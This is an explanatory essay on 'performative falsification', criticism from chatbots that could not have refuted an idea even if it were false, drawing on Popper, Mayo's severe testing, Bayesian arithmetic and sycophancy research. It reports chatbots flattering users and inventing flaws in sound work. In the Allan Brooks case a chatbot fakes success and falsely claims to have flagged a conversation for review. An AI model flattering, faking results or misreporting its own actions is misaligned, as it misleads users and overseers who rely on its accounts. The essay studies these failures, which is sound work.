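# Performative falsification: when language models help users test their own ideas

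## What is performative falsification?

Many people now develop plans, theories and arguments with a chatbot, then ask the same chatbot to find flaws in their ideas. Guides to prompting recommend this. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) advises users to ask for criticism when a mistake would have serious consequences, because assistants designed to be helpful may make a weak plan feel stronger than it is. In *Adversarial Co-Thinking* (2026), a researcher in human-computer interaction describes using AI tools as a sparring partner when no colleague was free, and having to learn how to get criticism from them instead of reassurance.

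In a session of this kind, a user might type "try to kill this idea", and the chatbot might raise five objections and then answer all of them successfully. The user leaves more confident in the idea. But if the chatbot would have produced the same objections and answers had the idea been wrong, the session gave the user no information about the idea and no reason to be more confident in it.

Performative falsification is criticism that is presented as an attempt to refute an idea but would not have refuted it even if it were false. "Falsification" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should expose their claims to tests that could disprove them. "Performative" here means done for show. The phrase is not an established technical term, and philosophers of science use the similar term "performativity" for something else. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen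 uses it to mean the capacity of a model or prediction to change the thing it describes, as when a forecast of a bank run causes one.

A real test, by contrast, is likely to turn out differently depending on whether the idea is true or false. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarizes the philosopher Deborah Mayo's definition of a severe test as one that would very probably have detected a flaw had there been one.

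### A four-day week, criticised twice

In this invented example, the manager of a software team believes that a four-day week would raise the team's output, because rested people make fewer errors. She asks a chatbot to attack the idea.

In the first invented exchange, the chatbot objects that shorter hours cannot solve every productivity problem, since bad tools and unclear priorities would remain. It then answers that a four-day week can still be one useful measure among several. The manager asks what would follow if the team simply finished fewer features. The chatbot replies that counting features misses the point, because "meaningful output" matters more and rested people do more meaningful work. Finally, it says it has considered and ruled out the theory that staff would do all their present work in half the time. It concludes that the idea has held up well under serious scrutiny.

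In the second invented exchange, the chatbot asks how the manager would count errors, and they settle on the number of faults customers report per hundred changes to the software. It suggests that her team work four days a week for three months while a similar team stays on five, and that both teams record their errors and finished features. It then says the manager should give up the idea in its present form if, at the end of the trial, the four-day team's error rate is no lower than the other team's or it has finished no more work.

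The first exchange shows three forms of empty testing. The remark that shorter hours cannot solve everything is a straw man, because the manager claimed only an improvement. The switch from output to "meaningful output" is a rescue by redefinition, because a drop in finished work no longer counts against the idea. The theory about doing all the work in half the time was never plausible, and rejecting it does not test the serious alternative, that losing a day reduces output by more than fewer errors raise it.

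Suppose a four-day week would cut this team's output by a tenth. The first exchange could still run word for word as before. With very little editing, it could also serve a manager who believed in a six-day week, since longer hours cannot solve every problem either and can also be said to produce more meaningful output. The second exchange is different because the manager commits to a number that could count against her idea. Only the trial would test the idea, and until someone runs it, she has no more reason to believe in the four-day week than she had before the exchange.

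Everything in the first exchange may still be true. Shorter hours, for example, cannot solve every productivity problem. An empty session is also not evidence against the idea, which may be a good one. Such conversations can be useful for other purposes. The researcher in *Adversarial Co-Thinking* wanted friction from the tools more than insight, reasoning that even bad ideas can spark better ones. The problem arises when the user treats that friction as a test of the idea.

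Explicitly asking a model for a refutation does not guarantee one. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) reports experiments with small models that write computer code. Popper's vocabulary brought no separable gain in accuracy, and neither did having a model judge its own work. But when input had made the models perform worse, evidence from running the programs could repair the damage. The experiments covered only small models and one kind of task, but the result matches the difference between the manager's two exchanges. Running a program tests the code, as the three-month trial would test the four-day week.

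### Language models, human ratings and sycophancy

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that uses the text so far to calculate the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. That text includes the user's earlier messages and the model's earlier replies, so both shape the next reply.

As *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes, developers usually train such a model in at least three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from curated examples of instructions and good responses. In preference training, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people preferred.

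One common method for the last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fit a second program, the reward model, to score responses. In a standard formula, if d is the score of response A minus the score of response B, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−d). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that about 73% of raters prefer A. The developers then train the language model to write responses that score well. The formula has no term for truth, so truth raises a response's score only to the extent that raters notice and reward it. If raters also prefer responses that agree with the user, agreement raises the score too.

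The result can be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or protect the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. Researchers measure it in quite different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies of models that accept false claims, endorse the user's conduct in a personal conflict, support the user's political views, or fail to question how the user has framed a request for advice.

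Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can amplify a small preference among raters. In their idealised account, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model originally agrees with a user's mistake half the time, and agreeing replies score one point higher than correcting ones. After training, the model agrees 73% of the time if β is 1 and 88% if β is 2. They also tested how often real reward models score agreement higher. They took factual questions to which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30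 to 40% of the prompts, and the correcting responses scored higher for the rest.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The training had included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. Its checks before launch had mostly looked good, although a few expert testers felt that something was slightly off. None of the standard launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, so good results on them were poor evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic.

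Yang and colleagues found that language models can be sycophantic before preference training, although much of the research literature has assumed that sycophancy comes from human ratings. They ran three sycophancy tests on published versions of three open models from every stage of their training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These are small models, and a company that adds a reward for thumbs-up clicks may well get a larger effect. Still, the finding fits with the one by Shapira and colleagues better than it first appears to, because if the reward favours agreement on a minority of prompts, the average won't necessarily rise every time.

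When chatbots give everyday advice, they are often sycophantic by favoring arguments that support what the user already thinks. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make 30 kinds of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. The researchers also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models, which were on average about as sycophantic, with no upward trend over time.

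### Why empty criticism is worse than flattery

When a chatbot flatters a user, it offers an opinion, and people have some practice discounting flattering opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that they do so with chatbots. Although the advice was sycophantic, participants who had leaned in opposite directions were closer together after the chat. The researchers suggest this is because users pick out the information in the advice and allow for the sycophancy they expect.

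Empty criticism is harder to discount than empty praise because it looks like the remedy for it. When a user who distrusts praise asks a chatbot to attack an idea and the idea survives, the user seems to have evidence from a passed test as well as the chatbot's good opinion. The participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment saw through the slant, but they were looking for advice rather than refutation, so their success may not carry over to users who ask for criticism.

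Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from outside Toronto, is an extreme case of someone who did ask for checks. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times report, describes how he spent three weeks in May 2025 convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. He had doubts throughout and asked for a reality check more than 50 times, but ChatGPT reassured him each time. When he wanted proof, it wrote programs meant to break standard encryption, and when these made little progress it faked success. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the newspaper, pointed out that chatbots' long, polished replies, often in numbered lists, look structured and rigorous, and Brooks did not have the training to tell whether they were.

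Brooks's formula was worthless, yet it passed every one of those checks. A sound formula could hardly have done better, so fifty reassurances gave him no more evidence than one, though to Brooks they must have seemed to add up. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that after Brooks caught on, ChatGPT also claimed repeatedly that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI. The company confirmed that the chatbot could not do this.

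### Where the fault lies

The fault is sometimes in the model, which has learned to favour the user's side even when the user asks for the opposite, and sometimes in the request. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) contrasts "Explain why X is true" with "Is X true or false? Explain why." The first wording presupposes that X is true. Similarly, a manager who asks for "some objections I can answer in front of the board" is requesting a performance, and a model that supplies one is following instructions.

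A request for harshness can also lead to the opposite error, over-critique, in which a model asserts flaws in sound work. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes how Opus 4.7 assessed a sound business argument. Without stored notes about the user, the model asserted a flaw in none of ten attempts and praised the argument for wisely rejecting a false choice. It asserted a flaw with each of ten notes left over from a student's request for strict grading, and in the condensed example it called the same move a straw man. Over-critique condemns the idea where performative falsification spares it, but in both cases the verdict depends on something other than the idea's merits.

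The fault can also lie in the conversation that the user and the model have built up together. Brooks finally stopped believing in his discovery when he described it to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance of its being real at close to zero. The reporters then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the original conversation and had them continue it. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, compared chatbots to improvising actors, who add to the scene they find themselves in. One conversation is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a model that rejects an idea in a new conversation may go along with it in the middle of a long collaboration.

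Performative falsification does not require an intent to deceive, because its definition concerns what the criticism could have revealed, not anyone's motives. Germani and Spitale object to the word "sycophancy" because a sycophant flatters for gain and a language model has nothing to gain. They prefer "complacency" and reserve "sycophancy" for developers who set out to keep users comfortable. Most researchers still use the older word, and the choice does not affect the definition of performative falsification. The manager in the first exchange may have wanted honest criticism of her four-day week, and the chatbot may have written nothing false about it.

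## What makes a criticism a real test?

### Popper and the risk of being wrong

Popper's account of testing goes back to a conversation in 1919 with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls telling Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit the theory. Adler explained it easily, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience. Popper replied that Adler could presumably now add this case to that experience.

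Popper complained that Adler had read each earlier case in the light of his own theory and then counted it as support. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, the first man may need to prove to himself that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Freud's theory could explain both men just as easily. Popper could not think of any behaviour that would have counted against either theory, and he came to see this as a weakness, though admirers of the theories considered it a great strength.

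Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, predicted that the sun's gravity bends passing starlight, so stars that appear close to the sun should look slightly displaced. Astronomers can photograph such stars only during an eclipse, then compare the picture with one of the same stars at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the displacement. The risk impressed Popper, because photographs that showed no shift would have refuted the theory, and everybody before Einstein would have expected no shift.

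Popper concluded that anyone who looks for confirmations can find them for nearly any theory. A confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people unaware of the theory would have expected to fail. He also wanted researchers to agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. He did not think untestable ideas were worthless, and he expected that much of what Freud and Adler had noticed would one day become part of a testable psychology.

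Falsifiability in this sense is a property of theories, and a falsifiable theory can still be tested in a way that could not refute it. The manager's belief in the four-day week was falsifiable, since a fall in output would have refuted it, but her first exchange with the chatbot did not put it at risk. For a similar reason, Deborah Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, applies Popper's question to inquiries instead of theories. She points out that plenty of silly theories were falsifiable, since they turned out to be false. In her view, an inquiry is unscientific when it handles evidence in a way that protects the claim whatever happens.

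### Why sincerity is not enough

Popper tried to put a number on how well a hypothesis has stood up to tests, which he called its degree of corroboration. The main part of the measure that Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, proposed compares two probabilities. P(e|h) is the probability of the evidence e if the hypothesis h is true, and P(e) is the probability of the same evidence overall:

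(P(e|h) − P(e)) / (P(e|h) + P(e))

The formula gives zero when the evidence was as probable overall as it would be if the hypothesis were true. Adler could fit any case to his theory, so a good fit was certain whether or not the theory was true. Both probabilities are therefore 1, and the formula correctly gives zero.

Popper nevertheless thought the formula was not enough on its own, because it is easy to select evidence that favours a hypothesis and feed it in. He insisted that the number measures corroboration only if the evidence comes from sincere efforts to overthrow the hypothesis, and he admitted that "The requirement of sincerity cannot be formalized." He also thought that a theory is better confirmed the more ingenious the failed attempts to refute it, but that no definition could completely capture ingenuity.

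Performative falsification is possible because a chatbot can write a determined-sounding attack on an idea whether or not the attack had any chance of succeeding. Readers can't tell from the transcript whether the attack was sincere, and it isn't clear what sincerity would mean for a language model. The user's sincerity doesn't make the criticism a real test either.

### Severity: what the test would have found

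Mayo judges a test by what it would probably have found if the claim were false, not by what the tester intended. At minimum, she holds, a person has no evidence for a claim if nothing has been done to rule out the ways it could be false. If a method was practically guaranteed to agree with the claim, she calls the result "bad evidence, no test". In her favourite example, a Texan fires at the side of a barn, paints a bull's-eye around the tightest cluster of holes and presents himself as a marksman. The holes are in the bull's-eye, but they would have been however badly he shot. Similarly, if a chatbot raises only the objections it can already answer, the user's idea will survive them even if it is false.

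A more serious case comes from Duke University, where more than 100 patients joined clinical trials between 2007 and 2010. A statistical model was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would suit each patient. Researchers test such a model on data they did not use to build it, and the Duke team reported doing so. A student later revealed that the team had removed over half of the original samples and kept the ones that fitted the model best. When researchers at another cancer centre applied the method and kept the data for building the model separate from the data for testing it, the model predicted no better than chance. Mayo remarks that the developers' strong belief in their model could not make up for the poor testing.

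Mayo's positive requirement is that the claim must agree with the result and, with high probability, would not have passed so well if it were false. Her newer wording, in *Severe Testing* (2025), is that the test probably would have found evidence of a flaw "just if" the flaw is there. She adds in a note that a sincere search for flaws isn't enough, although some readers take Popper to mean that it is.

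Sincerity isn't necessary either. A rival who wants to humiliate the manager may test her idea more severely than a well-meaning friend would. A computer has no attitude towards the program it runs, but the program still crashes if it is faulty. *Falsification, Not Exposure* attributes the repairs in its coding experiments to criticism from outside the model. The researchers held their own hypothesis to a similar standard by registering their predictions in advance and including placebo feedback.

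Some patients in a trial of a headache pill receive a placebo so that the test can fail. Equal relief in that group would show that the drug wasn't responsible. Amanda Coston applies this idea to algorithms in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. A tool meant to predict which applicants will do well on a course should predict their success better than it predicts their race or gender. In her admissions example, the test established this for gender but not for race. The same procedure therefore gave two different answers, which the chatbot's defence of the four-day week could not have done.

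### One result, several claims

A test can be severe for one claim and weak for a bolder claim about the same thing. Mayo shows this with a toy example that tests whether the average temperature of a body of water is above 150 degrees Fahrenheit. The average of 100 readings is 152, with a standard error of one degree.

If the true temperature were 150, about 98% of such samples would have produced an average lower than 152. The claim that the water is above 150 degrees has therefore passed with a severity of about 0.98. The severity is 0.84 for the claim that it is above 151, and only 0.16 for the claim that it is above 153, since a true temperature of 153 would usually have produced an average higher than 152.

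The eclipse photographs had limits of the same kind. By Mayo's account, they supported a deflection greater than Newton's physics allowed, but astronomers had no stringent estimate of its size until they studied radio signals from quasars in the 1960s. They also had to test, one by one, explanations that would have saved Newton's theory.

People who bring ideas to a chatbot often confuse these levels. For example, a conversation may be a good test of whether a company can afford a four-day week, and the plan may pass. The user then feels that the whole plan has survived criticism, although the conversation never addressed whether output would rise.

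### The arithmetic of surviving a criticism

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence comes in, have another way to measure how much passing a test supports an idea. If a share s of sound ideas and a share u of flawed ideas would survive a criticism, the likelihood ratio of survival is s/u, which is how many times more likely a sound idea is to survive than a flawed one.

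To apply it, take the odds that the idea is sound before the criticism and multiply them by s/u. If p is the starting probability, the probability after survival is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)u)

A person who is 50% confident that an idea is sound has odds of 1 to 1 before the idea survives a criticism. If 95% of sound ideas and 90% of flawed ones would survive, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and confidence should rise to about 51%. If 90% of sound ideas and only 20% of flawed ones would survive, the ratio is 4.5 and confidence should rise to about 82%. The first criticism is nearly worthless as a test because almost all flawed ideas survive it, even though more sound ideas survive it than survive the second.

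The table sets these two invented cases beside two others. All of them start from 50%.

| Criticism | Sound ideas that survive (s) | Flawed ideas that survive (u) | Ratio s/u | Confidence after survival | Confidence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty ritual | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% | Failure is impossible |
| Weak objection | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| Strong test | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% | 11% |
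| Indiscriminate attack | 5% | 5% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The indiscriminate attack is an example of over-critique: it would flag 95% of flawed ideas but also 95% of sound ones, so neither outcome should change anyone's mind. It fails Mayo's "just if" condition, which requires a test to find flaws just when they exist. A user who asks for brutal criticism learns nothing from it until they know how the same critic treats good work.

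A test can also be much more informative in one direction than the other. Coston designed hers to seldom approve an algorithm that fails her standard, and she accepts that it may not approve one that meets it. If, for instance, an algorithm that meets the standard had a 50% chance of passing (s) and one that doesn't had a 5% chance (u), passing would raise confidence from 50% to 91%, while failing would lower it only to about 34%. She therefore treats a failure to establish validity as inconclusive.

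An idea's probability after a test also depends on its probability beforehand. Allan Brooks's formula started well below 50%, since very few revolutionary discoveries claimed by people without mathematical training turn out to be real. If it started at 1%, passing even the strong test in the table would raise it to only about 4%.

Nobody knows s and u exactly for a single conversation, although experimenters can estimate them for a model by giving it many ideas of known quality. The formula is still useful without precise figures because it draws attention to u. People who have just watched an idea survive criticism seldom ask whether a bad idea would have survived too.

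### Ten objections or one?

Whether a long list of objections is a thorough test depends on how the objections are related. Suppose an idea survives ten weak objections, each with a ratio of 1.06. If the objections are independent, the ratios multiply to about 1.7, which raises confidence from 50% to about 63%. Objections are independent if, among flawed ideas, surviving one makes an idea no more likely to survive the next, and the same is true among sound ideas.

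If the ten objections are the same objection in different words, an idea that survives the first will survive the other nine whether it is sound or flawed. Those nine have a likelihood ratio of 1, so confidence stays at about 51%. For example, "the costs may be too high", "have you considered the budget?" and "resources are limited" are a single objection, because one answer addresses all three.

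Even at its best, such a list is a slow way to learn. It would take about 28 independent weak objections to match the strong test in the table. Two independent strong tests would bring confidence to about 95%.

Mayo uses her own weight to show why independent checks matter. Before a trip to Britain, she weighs herself on two scales at home and one at her doctor's office. She then checks the scales by weighing herself again while holding three copies of her one-pound book, and all three show the extra three pounds. When she returns, each scale shows that she has gained four or five pounds, while the books still weigh the same. Any one scale might be faulty, but it would be a preposterous coincidence if all three weighed the books correctly and her incorrectly. Three readings from one scale would have been much weaker evidence that she had gained weight. Ten objections from one model in one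 conversation are closer to repeated readings from one scale, because whatever makes the model miss a flaw the first time will probably still affect it the tenth time.

### If survival counts for an idea, failure must count against it

The figures in the table obey a rule that AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Before looking at a piece of evidence, a person can work out how confident they would be after each possible result. The average of those figures, weighted by how probable each result is, must equal their confidence now:

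P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

In the weak case, an idea that starts at 50% has a 92.5% chance of surviving, which would raise confidence to just over 51%, and a 7.5% chance of failing, which would lower it to 33%. Multiplying each chance by the resulting confidence gives 47.5% and 2.5%, which add up to 50%. In the strong case, the idea has a 55% chance of surviving, which would raise confidence to 82%, and a 45% chance of failing, which would lower it to 11%. The weighted average is again 50%.

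If surviving a criticism would make someone more confident in an idea, failing it would have to make them less confident. A user who is already certain that the chatbot will end by defending her idea therefore can't gain confidence from the defence. When she is less than certain, the defence can raise her confidence, but by less the more she expected it.

Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with the witch trials that Friedrich Spee, a seventeenth-century priest, observed as confessor to many of the accused. If an accused woman fled, the court took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, it said the devil had held her back. Anyone who followed a single trial heard only one of these arguments, which might have sounded reasonable. Spee saw enough trials to notice that the court drew the same conclusion from opposite facts. Chatbot users usually see only one of the arguments. The manager never found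 out what the chatbot would have told her about a team that finished more features, so she could not see that it would have treated either result as support for the four-day week.

Popper built a similar condition into his measure of corroboration. If some evidence supports a hypothesis, the absence of that evidence must undermine it, and he thought any definition without this consequence would be paradoxical. He and the Bayesians disagreed about much, including whether scientists should want probable theories, but they agreed on this condition.

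### When blaming something else is legitimate

A failed prediction rarely refutes an idea by itself. Suppose the manager runs her trial and the four-day team makes as many errors as before. She predicted fewer because she believes rested people make fewer errors, but she also assumed that the two teams were comparable, their work was equally difficult, and customers kept reporting faults as before. The result shows only that at least one of these beliefs is false.

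The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment in physics can reveal an error somewhere in a group of assumptions, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument well beyond physics, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine problem. So rejecting a criticism by questioning an assumption behind it isn't automatically an evasion. If a chatbot challenges a manager's case for shorter hours by citing a study that found no benefit, the manager may fairly answer that the study covered assembly lines, where output depends on the speed of the machines.

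Bayesians deal with this problem by giving each assumption its own probability. Suppose the manager is 80% confident in her idea and 60% confident that the teams were comparable, and treats the two as independent. Suppose also that a bad result was impossible if both beliefs were true, and had a 50% chance otherwise. After the bad result, her confidence in the idea should fall from 80% to 62%, and her confidence in the comparison from 60% to 23%, so she may reasonably suspect the comparison first. A sceptical colleague who started with 60% for the idea and 80% for the comparison would end with 23% for the idea and 62% for the comparison.

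Mayo objects that this describes what each of them will blame without identifying what went wrong. People can adjust the starting probabilities to put the blame where they want it. She prefers to test the suspect assumptions separately. Her example is the discovery of prions, the infectious proteins behind diseases such as kuru. Biologists believed that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, the material of genes. When Stanley Prusiner's preparations appeared to contain only protein, he at first thought he had made a mistake.

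That was a legitimate reply to an awkward result, and researchers could check it. Ultraviolet light, boiling and hospital disinfectants destroy viruses and bacteria, so at least one of them should have worked if nucleic acid had been present. None eliminated the infectious agent, but substances that attack proteins deactivated it. Researchers had to give up the old belief, and Prusiner received a Nobel Prize in 1997.

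The manager can treat her own doubts in the same way. If she suspects that the comparison team had an unusually easy three months, she can check the records of what each team worked on. A reply that only removes the objection and can't be checked separately is an ad hoc rescue, which Popper's follower Imre Lakatos studied closely. Because of the Duhem–Quine problem, she can reasonably question an assumption, but she still has to find out whether it was false.

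### Where Mayo and the Bayesians disagree

Most Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, which says that a result bears on the choice between two hypotheses only through how probable each hypothesis made that result. Mayo thinks this leaves something out, because she also wants to know what other results the procedure could have produced and how often it would have misled.

A user might submit an idea to the strong test from the table repeatedly, each time in a new conversation, and stop as soon as the model approves. A flawed idea has a 20% chance of approval each time, so if the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one approval in five is about 67%. A sound idea is almost certain to get one. If the user reports only the approval, a reader who assumes there was a single test will raise their confidence that the idea is sound from 50% to 82%. A reader who knows that the user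 allowed up to five attempts should raise it only to 60%. If the complete record shows four rejections followed by one approval, the idea is almost certainly flawed.

Bayesians and Mayo agree that hiding the rejections is misleading. Once they have taken the four rejections and the approval into account, Bayesians ignore the user's plan to stop at the first approval. Mayo holds that the plan still matters because it affects how often the whole procedure would end in a wrong conclusion.

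Statisticians often use the likelihood ratio to compare one specific hypothesis with another, but Mayo objects that the better of the two may still be badly tested. In an example she takes from her opponents, a single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the rival hypothesis that 90% of swans are white is infinite. Yet that swan does very little to rule out the possibility that only 30% or 60% are white. The chatbot made this sort of comparison when it measured the four-day week against the theory that staff would do all their work in half the time.

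The ratio s/u avoids this problem because "flawed" covers every way the idea could fail, but this makes u an average over very different flaws. Suppose half of the flawed plans of a certain kind contain an arithmetical error and half rest on a false premise, and a critic catches 95% of the arithmetical errors and none of the false premises. Then u is 52.5%, and if 95% of sound plans survive, survival raises confidence in a plan from 50% to 64%. That figure is correct as an average, but a user would learn more from Mayo's way of reporting the result, which is that the plan has passed a severe test for arithmetical errors but no test of its premises.

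*A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) argues in turn that Mayo's account neglects the research context and how specific a hypothesis's predictions are. It holds that Bayesians can value severity through specific, risky predictions, which increase the evidence a researcher can expect before running a test. The manager takes a much bigger risk by forecasting that errors will fall by between 20% and 30% than by forecasting that errors will change. Mayo replies that a hypothesis is risky only in relation to a particular test. She also finds it inconsistent to praise severity before a test and then assess the result the same way whether or not the test was severe.

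This dispute matters for statistics and can change the verdict on a mediocre test, but not on an empty one. If the chatbot would have defended the four-day week whatever its merits, then s and u are equal and the Bayesian's confidence does not change. On Mayo's account, the idea has passed no test, because the exchange had almost no chance of exposing a flaw.

### Ideas that make no predictions

Many of the ideas that people bring to a chatbot are definitions, moral principles or philosophical arguments, which no empirical trial could refute. Popper thought the demand for real tests applied to such ideas too. In the preface to the English edition of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he describes a single method for all rational discussion, in philosophy as much as in science, which is to state a problem clearly and examine the proposed solutions critically. He asks people to try as hard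 as they can to overthrow their own solutions, and adds that this works only if they have stated them in a definite form.

A counterexample can count against a definition just as a failed prediction counts against a theory. For a long time, many philosophers thought that knowledge was justified true belief. But someone might glance at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has good reason to believe the time it shows, and that time happens to be correct, so her belief meets the definition. Yet on reflection, most people would deny that she knows the time. Searching for such cases is a real test because a definition with no counterexamples would survive it.

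A criticism is stronger still if it derives a contradiction from the idea itself. Early set theorists assumed that for every condition, there is a set of all the things that satisfy it. Bertrand Russell considered the condition of being a set that is not a member of itself. The set of all such sets would be a member of itself if and only if it was not. This contradiction showed, without any observation, that the assumption was false as stated.

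The Duhem–Quine problem also arises in ethics, because a counterexample depends on a judgement about the case. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs. Someone who defends the principle that people should always do whatever saves the most lives may accept that the surgeon should do it, or may argue that such a practice would lead to more deaths in the end because people would stop going to hospitals. Both replies are legitimate, and both commit the defender to something critics can examine. But if the defender answers that saving lives "properly understood" excludes this case, without explaining what the proper understanding is, the principle no longer has definite consequences to criticise.

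The ratio s/u applies to these ideas too, as long as nobody knows in advance how the search for counterexamples will turn out. The search is a better test if fewer flawed principles would survive it. "Not everyone will share this value" can be raised against every moral principle, so surviving that objection is no evidence for a principle. The surgeon's case is a better test because it is a problem for some principles but not for others. For example, a rule against using a person merely as a means gives the answer that most people expect.

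## When does an objection miss the idea?

A criticism can be true, well written and on topic but still miss an idea, because it addresses something the idea does not depend on. We can see what an objection has to address by laying out the manager's argument. Her premises are that an extra day off leaves people rested and that rested people make fewer errors. She concludes that a four-day week would raise the team's output.

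Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, use a standard distinction between three kinds of attack. A rebuttal attacks the conclusion, for instance by citing a trial in which a similar team's output fell. An underminer attacks a premise, perhaps with evidence that staff spend their free Fridays on second jobs and come back no more rested. An undercutter attacks the step from the premises to the conclusion. For example, a critic could accept that the team would make fewer errors, but point out that it currently spends only two hours a week correcting them, so avoiding errors couldn't make up for losing a day.

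The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued common patterns of argument and gave each one a set of critical questions that help a critic find its weak points. For an argument from cause to effect, such as the manager's, the questions include how strong the causal link is and whether something else could interfere with it. For an attack on someone's character, the questions are whether the accusation is true and whether it is relevant to the claim. If the manager exaggerated the results of earlier trials, a critic has reason to check her figures, but the exaggeration doesn't affect whether rested people make fewer errors.

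A critical question is only the start of an objection. A chatbot can ask "could other factors interfere?" about almost any causal claim. Its objection addresses the four-day week only once it names a factor, such as a client who insists on a meeting every weekday.

### What argument-quality scores measure

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) reviews theories of good argument from Aristotle onwards and draws 15 criteria from them, including overall quality. Four matter most here, and this objection can illustrate them: "The team releases its software on Fridays, so a four-day week would lower its output."

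The premise is acceptable if it is reasonable to believe that the team releases on Fridays. It is relevant if it helps decide whether output would fall. It is sufficient if it gives enough reason to conclude that output would fall. That is doubtful here because releasing is only one part of the team's work. The fourth criterion, global sufficiency, is met if the critic has dealt with the counterarguments that anyone could foresee. The obvious one is that the team could release on Thursdays.

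Wachsmuth and colleagues had three annotators score 320 short texts from online debates on each criterion, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). All three found an argument in 304 of the texts. Of these, a majority of annotators gave the top score to 124 for relevance, 51 for acceptability, 13 for sufficiency and only one for global sufficiency, which requires rebutting the counterarguments that can be anticipated. The one text that did this opposed a ban on plastic water bottles and answered the worry about waste by pointing to compostable bottles. People wrote these texts before chatbots were in common use, so critics were already neglecting the best reply to their own arguments.

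An objection can score highly for clarity and relevance without being a severe test, so the manager can't judge its severity from the text alone. Suppose the chatbot objects that a four-day week would make meetings harder to schedule. This is clear, probably true and relevant to how much work gets done. But meetings would be harder to schedule whether output rose or fell, so the objection can't help her find out which would happen.

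Sufficiency comes closest to severity, because an objection that gives good enough reason to reject an idea should be hard to raise against a sound idea. Clarity is a poor guide to sufficiency, since the correlation between the annotators' scores for the two was 0.37.

Presentation may influence automated judges even more. In *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a language model applied the same 15 criteria to pairs of essays that made the same main argument, one written by a person and one by a model. The judge favoured the model's essay in 96% of debates, but when it saw only a statement of each main argument, it favoured the model's version in 63%. Most of the preference therefore came from how the essays developed the argument. A user who asks a second chatbot to grade the first one's objections may get a high grade for much the same reason.

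### Three kinds of straw man

An objection misses the idea completely if it attacks a position the user never held. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) distinguishes three ways this can happen, and a critic of the four-day week could use any of them.

In the textbook case, an objection misses the idea by distorting it. The chatbot might object that output can't keep rising as hours fall, since a team that never worked would produce nothing. But the manager proposed removing only one day, so she can accept this objection without changing her claim.

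In the second kind, the weak man, the critic accurately reports a real argument but picks the weakest one available. If the manager also mentioned that the office would use less electricity, the chatbot might show that the saving is trivial and conclude that the case for a four-day week is poor. Or it might refute a blogger who promised that output would double. In both cases, the chatbot does not examine her main argument about errors.

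The third kind is the hollow man, which has no real defender. An example is "Some people say a rested team can do a week's work in one inspired afternoon." Aikin and Casey consider the vague "some say" a sign of a hollow man.

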